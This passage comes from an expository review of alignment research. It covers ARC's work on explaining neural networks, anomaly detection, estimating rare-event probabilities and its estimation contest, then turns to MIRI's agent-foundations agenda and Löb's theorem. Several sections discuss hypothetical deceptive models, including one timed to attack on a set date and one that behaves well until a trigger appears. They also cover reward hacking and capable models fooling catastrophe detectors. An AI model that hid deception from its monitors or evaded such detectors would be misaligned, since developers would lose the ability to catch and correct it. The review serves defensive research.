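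This is a good reason to work on the definition first, but a weaker reason to work on anomaly detection before the search, because using explanations also requires a definition. ARC used covariance propagation as a stand-in for one. It said it was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where this method correctly predicted how much a network's output varied. It could have put more effort into the search using the same stand-in. ARC's argument for going back and forth between the tasks was that knowing what an explanation is for helps to define one. That is plausible, but it means the tasks were never really separate.

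ARC found one question related to the search for explanations that needs no definition. The question is whether training could produce a network that tells good plans of action from bad ones if people could label every possible plan correctly, including those with perfect fakes. If it couldn't, then in a sense the original model did not "know" that it was tampering with the cameras, and no method could elicit the knowledge. ARC treated this question as the way to make progress. A negative answer would have been early and very damaging evidence against ARC's approach. A positive answer would have been less informative, because ARC had only an intuition that a similar argument would then show that explanations could be found.

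ARC also argued that the search might succeed. Training already finds the network, so if the explanation is no bigger than the network, a similar search might find it in a similar time. An explanation of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, could also have up to 175 billion parameters. No person could read an explanation that long, but ARC wanted explanations that computers could use.

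Some explanations are bigger than the thing they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in the grid depend on small moving patterns such as the "glider", and others might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. ARC pointed out that gliders matter only because they often arise by chance in a large grid, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation would also find them. ARC conjectured that finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model. It had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that this holds in the worst case.

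### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's confidence that there are explanations to find comes from a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why. Neyman applied the principle to circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), suggesting that every surprising behaviour has a short deductive explanation. A trained network is surprising in this sense because it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights.

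ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. For a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. But some circuits produce none for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

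The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program *V*, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes *V* accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

"Reasonable" here means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. If *V* could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever the correct "yes" answers to a question all have short proofs, the correct "no" answers do too.

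The conjecture requires less, because *V* may accept good evidence that turns out to be misleading. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only the scrambled bits then determine whether an input violates the property. With *n* = 10, they have 1,024 settings that end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros again after scrambling. On average one setting does so, but there is about a 37 per cent chance that none does, in which case the circuit has the property. *V* has to accept on this basis, because some of these circuits do have the property and there may be no better explanation for it.

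A principle like this must specify which facts are surprising enough to require a reason. Jacob Hilton, who works at ARC, suggested using the length of the statement. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different statements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and those need no explanation.

ARC wrote that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. Precise statements whose refutation would count against a whole agenda are rare in alignment research. But a note with the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing", and adds that ARC formulated it in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC expected that nobody could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics,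 so only a refutation was likely to settle it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, an outside follow-up, derives much stronger versions from the conjecture and one plausible extra assumption. This may help critics, because disproving any of those versions would cast doubt on the original.

### Hidden structure and the case for watching training

Even if the conjecture is true, the right advice may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does, so that if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

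A scrambled program still has an explanation, which consists of the original code and the random choices used to scramble it. Anyone given this explanation can check it by repeating the scrambling, but there may be no feasible way to recover it from the scrambled program alone. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, ARC could not hope to explain every trained network, however good its definition of an explanation.

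The proposed answer is to build the explanation alongside the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, describes monitoring training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. If the model learns a rule of thumb for the board game Go, the same rule is added to the explanation, so nobody has to recover it from the trained weights later.

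This avoids the cryptographic argument, which is about someone who sees only the finished code. It does not show that anybody can recognise new structure when it appears, and a complete log of training is not enough. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, can be described completely by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used. This description is very short, but getting any information out of it would mean training AlphaZero again. ARC therefore wants explanations that are longer but much quicker to use. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

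### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. He published his reasons in 2025 with ARC's support. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, whereas his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. He objected that the plan was extremely ambitious and that nobody knew what its algorithms would look like, though for the most part he did not claim that it was impossible.

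He doubted that ARC's belief in explanations held even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture claims that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could find no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC therefore had to suppose that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true.

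His greatest worry about finding explanations, though, was what he called empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so anyone explaining the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "this model behaves well when asked to" might count as one, and the explanation could then fail to reveal that the model is deceptive.

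An ARC staff member first replied that the question would become easier once ARC had a formal framework for heuristic arguments. After further discussion, he agreed that no realistic application could avoid the question, since any model that poses a risk will have learned from real data, and that ARC should to some extent work on it in parallel with the framework.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more ambitious answer. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside the network. It was once willing to accept as a brute fact that a queen is worth nine pawns. Now it hopes to derive how much losing a queen reduces a given model's chance of winning against a given opponent. ARC also prefers brute facts to be as simple as possible. For example, the link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model,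 while the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

This distinction is much clearer than the one ARC had in 2025. It also makes the task much harder, as the researcher acknowledged, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part a regularity.

One of Matolcsi's objections was that a search with limited capacity might use it on the wrong things. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its capacity rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception. ARC had considered starting from a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that recognises disastrous actions, and working backwards to the parts of the model that matter, but Matolcsi saw no concrete plan for doing so.

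The 2026 reply was that ARC probably doesn't need to allocate capacity in this way. A model with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, learned during training, which should help to answer typical questions about it. Unimportant details would be computed for each question instead of stored in the explanation. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to include. The researcher proposed including whatever helps to predict the model's errors in training, arguing that training could not have taught the model anything else. This is a reasonable way to choose what to include, but nobody has yet built the estimator that would use it.

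Matolcsi argued in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that an anomaly detector would often raise false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. Mark Xu had discussed this problem with Filan in 2023, when he expected false alarms in only about one case in a million if new cases resembled the training cases and a million of those were clean. He hoped that a model would often handle unfamiliar situations with a familiar mechanism, as when it uses the same method to add larger numbers than it has seen before.

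Xu also answered the objection that a scheming model always acts for its usual reason, to gain power. Suppose a model checks the date every day and plans to attack on day 50. An explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the detector raises the alarm. But for the same reason, the detector might raise the alarm at any model that sees a new year for the first time, and Xu accepted that this was a problem.

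ARC's newer idea was to look for tampering by removing some of the AI's actions. If the AI has faked two cameras, removing half its work may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty stand. Honest protection should not produce such a contradiction. Matolcsi replied that it could if the AI was defending the cameras from a robber, because removing half the defence would let the robber fake just one. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution. By 2026 ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work, though many ARC researchers remained optimistic.

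ARC's other intended use for explanations was low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. If developers run 10,000 tests and see no disaster, they cannot tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. An explanation might show that disaster requires several unlikely conditions at once, and the estimator could then combine the probabilities of those conditions.

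In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that turns dangerous when a request is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of every 10,000 requests and the three are independent, the probability that a request has all three is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. But unkind requests may tend to be untrue too, and the model's weights may contain no information about how often the properties coincide. ARC replied that its estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi thought this reasonable, but he had never managed to find out exactly what "as well as the model does" meant. The later plan to add each fact to the explanation as the model learns it gives the phrase a clearer meaning, if the plan is feasible.

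He also raised an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Any test distribution people can write down gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would then be too small to affect training. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

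The experimental results were also discouraging, because ARC's method based on the presumption of independence did worse than one that searches for inputs likely to cause the rare behaviour. In a talk also called *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods that use the network's internals still did better than simple random sampling. His team had since turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it hoped to show that beating sampling is possible in general. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains this goal.

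## ARC's second narrowing: estimating outputs better than sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the single aim of estimating a neural network's average output more accurately than by sampling (running the network on random inputs). For years it had wanted to deduce good estimates from a network's weights, but it had no standard for when a method was good enough. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC adopted the standard that a method should do at least as well as sampling when given the same amount of computation.

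An average output matters for safety because it can be the probability of a catastrophe. Call the AI model *M* and the catastrophe detector *C*. The detector is a slow program that outputs 1 if the model's action is disastrous and 0 otherwise, so the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs *x* is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. Developers would search for the kinds of input that make this probability highest, and train the model to make it as low as possible on those inputs. If catastrophes are rare, random samples will probably contain none, and the developers will have nothing to train against.

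ARC's example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. But someone who knows they are independent can estimate each probability from about a million samples, or about three million in all, and multiply the results.

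As with Matolcsi's untrue, unnecessary and unkind requests, the estimate depends on the assumption that the conditions are independent, which three million samples cannot test. If one in every thousand occurrences of the first condition brought the other two with it, the probability of a catastrophe would be about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million samples would still almost certainly contain no such case. Whether the conditions are independent therefore has to be learned from the structure of the network.

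### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned its aim into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let *M*(θ, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ on input *x*, and let *A* and *V* be its average and variance over random inputs. Estimating *A* by averaging *N* random runs gives an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, so reducing the error to ε²*V* takes 1/ε² runs.

The first version of the principle says that every network architecture has an estimator *G*, and that for any weights θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which *G* meets three conditions for every ε:

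- It takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is no worse than that of sampling: (*G*(θ, π, ε) − *A*)² ≤ ε²*V*.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC now prefers the word "mechanistic" to "heuristic", but has no formal definition of it. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The network is tested on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it has no basis for changing its estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can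 return 1.

This seemingly strange way of treating evidence is suited to deceptive models, which may behave well on every input their developers try. A method that extrapolates from those inputs would then suggest that such a model is safe, even though it could behave badly on others.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that whenever sampling detects something an estimator missed, the explanation must have left out some structure. Suppose a circuit with a hundred input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50 per cent. Detecting the gap takes about 10,000 samples. A gap of that size is far too large to be an accident across 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated inputs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. The explanation would then include that fact, and the estimator could compute the exact answer by trying all 1,024 settings of those bits.

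If it had time for only 512 settings, it would treat the rest as even odds. When the outputs are effectively coin tosses, this gives an expected squared error of 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. The error is only four times smaller, which is why the general principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, not that it can beat it by a wide margin. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit, but this is a hope that does not follow from the principle.

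The first version also has a flaw. The explanation could consist of the number *A*, which the estimator would copy out. To prevent this, ARC split the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. For each context, let *A*(*c*) and *V*(*c*) be the average and variance of the output over random *x*. The estimator must now do well for randomly chosen contexts:

E[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *A*(*c*))²] ≤ ε² E[*V*(*c*)],

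where E is the average over *c*. A hundred-bit context can take more than 10³⁰ values, so an explanation about the size of the network has no room to list the answers. It has to contain something that helps with questions nobody has chosen yet. ARC does not ask for accuracy in every single context, because a context could itself be a complicated program, and an explanation written beforehand would say nothing about it.

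Even the repaired principle claims only that a good explanation exists, and developers would still need to find it. ARC therefore has another version, "train and explain", which formalises building the explanation alongside the network. The algorithm may take no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. This version of the conjecture now includes the search for explanations, which was the doubtful part of ARC's 2022 plan.

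### A result for random networks

The main published result so far, from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. All the layers have the same width, *n*. The weights are drawn at random from a bell curve with variance 2/*n*, and the inputs also follow a bell curve. The paper's algorithm reads the weights of one particular network and estimates the average value of each output.

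It does this with cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to larger groups of units. The user picks a maximum order *K*. With *K* = 1 the algorithm tracks little more than averages, with *K* = 2 it adds covariances, and with *K* = 3 it adds a measure of how three units vary together. As before, the step for the weighted sums is exact. Each unit then applies a function, which the algorithm approximates with a polynomial that is most accurate where a bell curve puts most of its values.

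ARC had described this general method in 2022, but its simple form cannot match sampling. In a network of width *n*, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√*n*, so its higher powers are tiny when the network is wide and the algorithm can safely drop them. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink with width, so dropping the terms that contain it leaves an error that stays the same however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the terms with repeated units separately. To test this, they removed this correction and a related one, and the error stopped falling with width, as their theory had predicted.

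They also found a compact way to store the larger tables. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million entries, but the algorithm can work with factors whose size grows only with the square of the width.

For networks of width *n* and any fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the advantage grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and error targets of about 1/*n*² or smaller, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

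The experiments used five random networks for each setting and compared the estimates with the average of about 17 billion samples. The figures below are for width 256. Doubling the number of samples halves sampling's squared error, so each factor applies both to the error at a given amount of computation and to the computation needed for a given error.

| Hidden layers | Best cumulant methods compared with sampling |
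|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once *K* reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the advantage held over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets and sometimes exceeded a factor of 100. Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error divided by the output's variance is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. If *K* is 4, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16.

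The result most relevant to safety concerns rare events. The researchers changed the last step of a four-layer network so that its average output equalled the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which are nearly useless for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30 per cent.

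They also trained a small network on these estimates instead of on samples. This student network, of width 8, learned to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, though ordinary training on samples was slightly more efficient. If the approach worked for large models, training could account for a disaster that had never appeared in any sample.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet seriously tried to optimise the code. That is probably fixable, but the dependence on random weights is a much deeper limitation.

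### The step to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Every network starts with random weights, so estimating the output of a random network is the base case. The inductive step is to update the estimator each time training adjusts the weights. ARC describes its result as part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

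In a wide random network, the values in each layer stay close to a bell curve, and low-order cumulants capture most of the difference. The estimator needs no advice, so the explanation π is empty. Training can make one particular connection among twenty units important, and an estimator would need advice to find it. The success of Wu and colleagues is therefore good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, but almost no evidence that anyone can find explanations.

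One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. An estimator that works on typical draws from that distribution would then also work on the trained network. Because the distribution is structured, this description would also compress the weights. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by applying a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse to its own weights. The useful structure could then be in the result of that calculation, while the weights look random.

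ARC has attempted one case that involves some training. The network has a single, very wide hidden layer, and training adjusts only the weights from this layer to the output. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. Instead, the explanation would store tables of coefficients describing the function the network computes, and ARC believed an algorithm could learn these tables during training. The estimator would still have to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and it was looking for a faster method for less extreme cases.

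### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks, in a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it was very confident they could be significantly improved. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

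Each entry receives a network's weights and a fixed computing budget, and must estimate the average value of every unit in the last layer. AIcrowd ranks entries by squared error, with some credit for leaving part of the budget unused. The networks have changed at each stage:

| Stage | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
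| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) presented the deeper networks as a substantially harder target. These networks favoured sampling over ARC's methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation compete. They set a Phase 2 deadline of 17 October 2026. When Phase 2 opened, they were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks to decide the prizes.

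Several participants report replacing random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly around a sphere, so that the errors from different inputs cancelled better. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by the participant skye_nygaard, reports a score 4.2 times better than the plain-sampling reference. Another participant, jamesrahenry, surveyed many other entries with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). The survey describes a mechanistic entry that cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77 per cent but was still about eight times less accurate than the evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

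These accounts cover only part of the field. The survey's first instalment, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and both disappeared after a final rescoring.

The method of evenly spread inputs also shows why "mechanistic" is hard to define. ARC's stricter rule forbids running the network on some inputs and treating the results as representative of the rest, which this method does. Yet the method might seem to pass ARC's rough test of avoiding random sampling, because it uses no random numbers once it has chosen its directions.

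Phase 1 did not refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle concerns the best possible algorithm and contestants had only six weeks to look for one. It did show that the methods of 2026 were far from handling deep networks, even random ones. Phase 2 is an easier test, with networks that have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling, although the organisers still expected depth to cause trouble. In an early account, *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo reported reaching about tenth place on the public leaderboard with third-order cumulant propagation, using only a quarter of the computing budget. The account also lists 25 ideas that failed.

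Changing the networks was reasonable if the purpose was to improve cumulant methods, but it makes the contest a weaker test of ARC's expectation that such methods will win. Separate prizes, worth $30,000 of the total, go to the best algorithmic ideas. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state a preference for mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so these prizes will not show which approach estimates best.

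### Where this left anomaly detection

Better estimates do not remove one weakness in the plan to train against a catastrophe detector. A model more capable than the detector may find ways to fool it, just as the cameras can be fooled in the vault problem. The estimator could then correctly calculate that the detector will almost never report a catastrophe, even though catastrophes are common.

ARC's intended remedy in 2025 was still mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would build an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and use it to construct an anomaly detector, *A*, that outputs 1 when the detector stays silent for an unusual reason. They would then train the model to keep the average of

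max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}

as low as possible, which penalises both visible catastrophes and suspicious silences. This requires the catastrophe detector to be robust enough that a model can fool it only by deliberately planning to.

By 2026, ARC had mostly set this work aside while it studied why models perform well in the first place. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives his own views rather than ARC's, Mike Winer, who worked on the random-network result, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He thinks the idea sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He believes that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

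Other researchers have tested detectors on models they had deliberately made to behave oddly, as in the "quirky" language model experiments mentioned earlier. None of those detectors was effective across all the tasks and models. These results are evidence about whether anomaly detection can be useful in practice, but they do not provide the definition of "unusual reason" that ARC wanted, or a guarantee that a more capable model could not evade the detector.

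### Progress on the easier part

The narrowing gave ARC problems that it could recognise as solved, because researchers can check by proof or experiment whether an algorithm matches sampling on a given kind of network. One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2025 that its theory was advancing faster than at any time since 2022. This is an insider's impression, but there is specific evidence for it. ARC credits the new aim with the corrections that made cumulant propagation work, because nobody had reason to look for them until the method had to beat sampling. Besides the MLP result, ARC found algorithms that compete with sampling for several problems in pure mathematics, including estimating the permanent of a random matrix, a sum similar to the determinant but without the minus signs.

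The new problems are also much easier to share. The 2022 proposals were hard for outsiders to attack because they used undefined terms, but the contest has now scored hundreds of entries. Winer suggests giving one academic the problem for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and giving another academic a problem from condensed matter physics. ARC also wants to find out how much language models can contribute, since they are well suited to improving a clear numerical score.

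The objection is that ARC has made its progress on the part of the plan that was least in doubt. Winer's list of what the full plan needs includes estimators, tools for turning the structure of a trained network into advice, a way to handle real-world data and a definition of the behaviour to aim for. The published results concern estimators. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure. Winer adds that it has spent very little time on real data, and that what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan needs all of these, so it will fail if any one of them proves impossible, however good the estimators become.

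Starting with random networks is still defensible. Any method that works throughout training has to work at the start, and a failure there would have revealed a problem with relatively little work. The techniques may also carry over to trained networks, if researchers can describe trained weights as random draws from a structured distribution. But this defence gets weaker the longer ARC spends perfecting its methods on random networks. Small trained networks are available now, and ARC's problem involving one trained layer shows that it can pose precise questions about them. Answering such a question would be a better test of the plan than another tenfold improvement on random networks, because it would be the first test that required an explanation of learned structure.

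The time and money involved are only partly documented. ARC published its plan for anomaly detection in November 2022 and changed its main aim in 2025, so it spent between two and three years on the earlier version. The random-network paper followed in May 2026, with six authors and funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The contest offers at least $150,000 in prizes, compared with the $274,000 that ARC spent on its 2022 contest for ideas about latent knowledge. The new programme still uses much of the earlier work, including cumulant propagation. The largest drawback is that answering the 2021 question, how to tell whether the diamond is really there, now depends on a theory of trained networks that does not yet exist.

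## MIRI's agent-foundations programme and the problems it took as hardest

Years before ARC needed a theory of trained networks, MIRI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, had begun with the more general question of what it means for any machine to reason and decide well. Its researchers wanted to clear up confusions that they thought would make any design for a safe system unreliable. They did not expect the answer to be such a design.

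*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains this aim with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because a position does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible sequence of moves to its end and works backwards to the best one. No computer could run this procedure in full, but it showed what a practical chess program approximates, and so why a given shortcut might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence.

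MIRI's researchers doubted that testing alone could justify confidence in a very capable system, because such a system may find strategies its builders never imagined. In a 2002 experiment, other researchers gave a search algorithm the task of building an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned part of the circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

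The agenda also covers how to correct a flawed system and how to give it good goals, but most of its open questions are about making agents reliable. Soares and Fallenstein divide these into four topics:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how to work out what would happen if the agent did something it will not in fact do.
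- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what the agent knows, but that it has not had time to work out.
- Vingean reflection: how to reason about agents smarter than oneself. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict what such agents will do.

The topics depend on one another. For example, the first two seemed to require a theory of logical uncertainty.

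MIRI chose problems that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for alignment, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI system. It also wanted problems on which it could make progress immediately, which excluded most of the work of aligning a real system, because nobody could begin that work without a design for the system. The problems MIRI took as hardest were therefore the hardest of those it knew how to start on.

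In the narrow sense, "agent foundations" means this agenda and the work that grew out of it. A note later added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) dates the name to 2016, when MIRI needed to distinguish the agenda from a new one about machine learning. People also use the term broadly for any theory of agency. Of MIRI's two verdicts, only the 2024 one was on agent foundations in the narrow sense.

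### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

An AI system might become far more capable by repeatedly building improved versions of itself. If it does this a thousand times, and each new version has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the original goals, the chance that the goals survive every step is only 37 per cent. This is why MIRI studied agents that build a new version only after proving that doing so is safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how to make the first agent's reasoning about its later versions reliable.

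The first agent cannot check everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. The first agent therefore needs a general argument, such as "My successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too."

To make this precise, suppose both agents use the same formal theory *T*, which could be the standard axioms of arithmetic. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Each agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe. By reading the successor's code, the first agent can prove that

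if the successor takes action *b*, then □(*b* is safe).

To conclude that *b* really is safe, it also needs

□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe.

This looks harmless, since it means only that proofs in *T* are reliable. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that

if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

So *T* can prove the missing step only for actions it can already prove safe one by one. If it could prove the step for every possible action, it could also prove every possible action safe, including disastrous ones.

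The theorem's proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *S*, then φ." Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Let φ be "draining the reactor is safe", and suppose *T* proves □φ → φ.

1. If *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then φ", because that is what *S* is.
2. If *T* proves *S*, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof.
3. Together, these two results give a proof of φ. So if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within *T*, so *T* proves □*S* → □φ.
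4. By assumption, *T* proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □*S* → φ.
5. But □*S* → φ is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
6. *T* can then prove □*S*, and step 4 gives φ.

This argument does not depend on the reactor. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*₀, but that successor cannot trust another agent that uses *T*₀. For ten generations of successors, the builders would have to start with an agent that uses *T*₁₀ and give each successor a theory with one fewer such assumption.

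This fixes the number of generations in advance. It also means that each agent can prove less than the one that built it, although the purpose was to build smarter agents. If proving that a useful action is safe requires *T*₅, every generation after the one that uses *T*₅ has to do without that action. The builders can't reverse the order either, because *T*₁ includes everything in *T*₀, so if *T*₀ could prove that *T*₁ was reliable, it could also prove that it was reliable itself.

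Soares and Fallenstein say that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. This is their reply to the objection that real agents will rely on probabilities instead of proofs. They report partial solutions in simplified models, but no general solution.

A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a later post about this line of research, raises a different doubt. An AI system might become very powerful while its highest level of reasoning stays fixed. The commenter thinks the problem matters for unlimited self-improvement, but would prefer research that avoids it. This seems a good reason to give the problem lower priority, provided developers can prevent the system from changing that level, because successor trust would then no longer be necessary.

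The theorem also has a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If *T* proves that both cooperate, each program will find the proof and cooperate. *T* can prove this conditional, which is written □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves φ, so they do cooperate. MIRI later announced that Andrew Critch had published a version for programs with limited resources.

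### Logical induction

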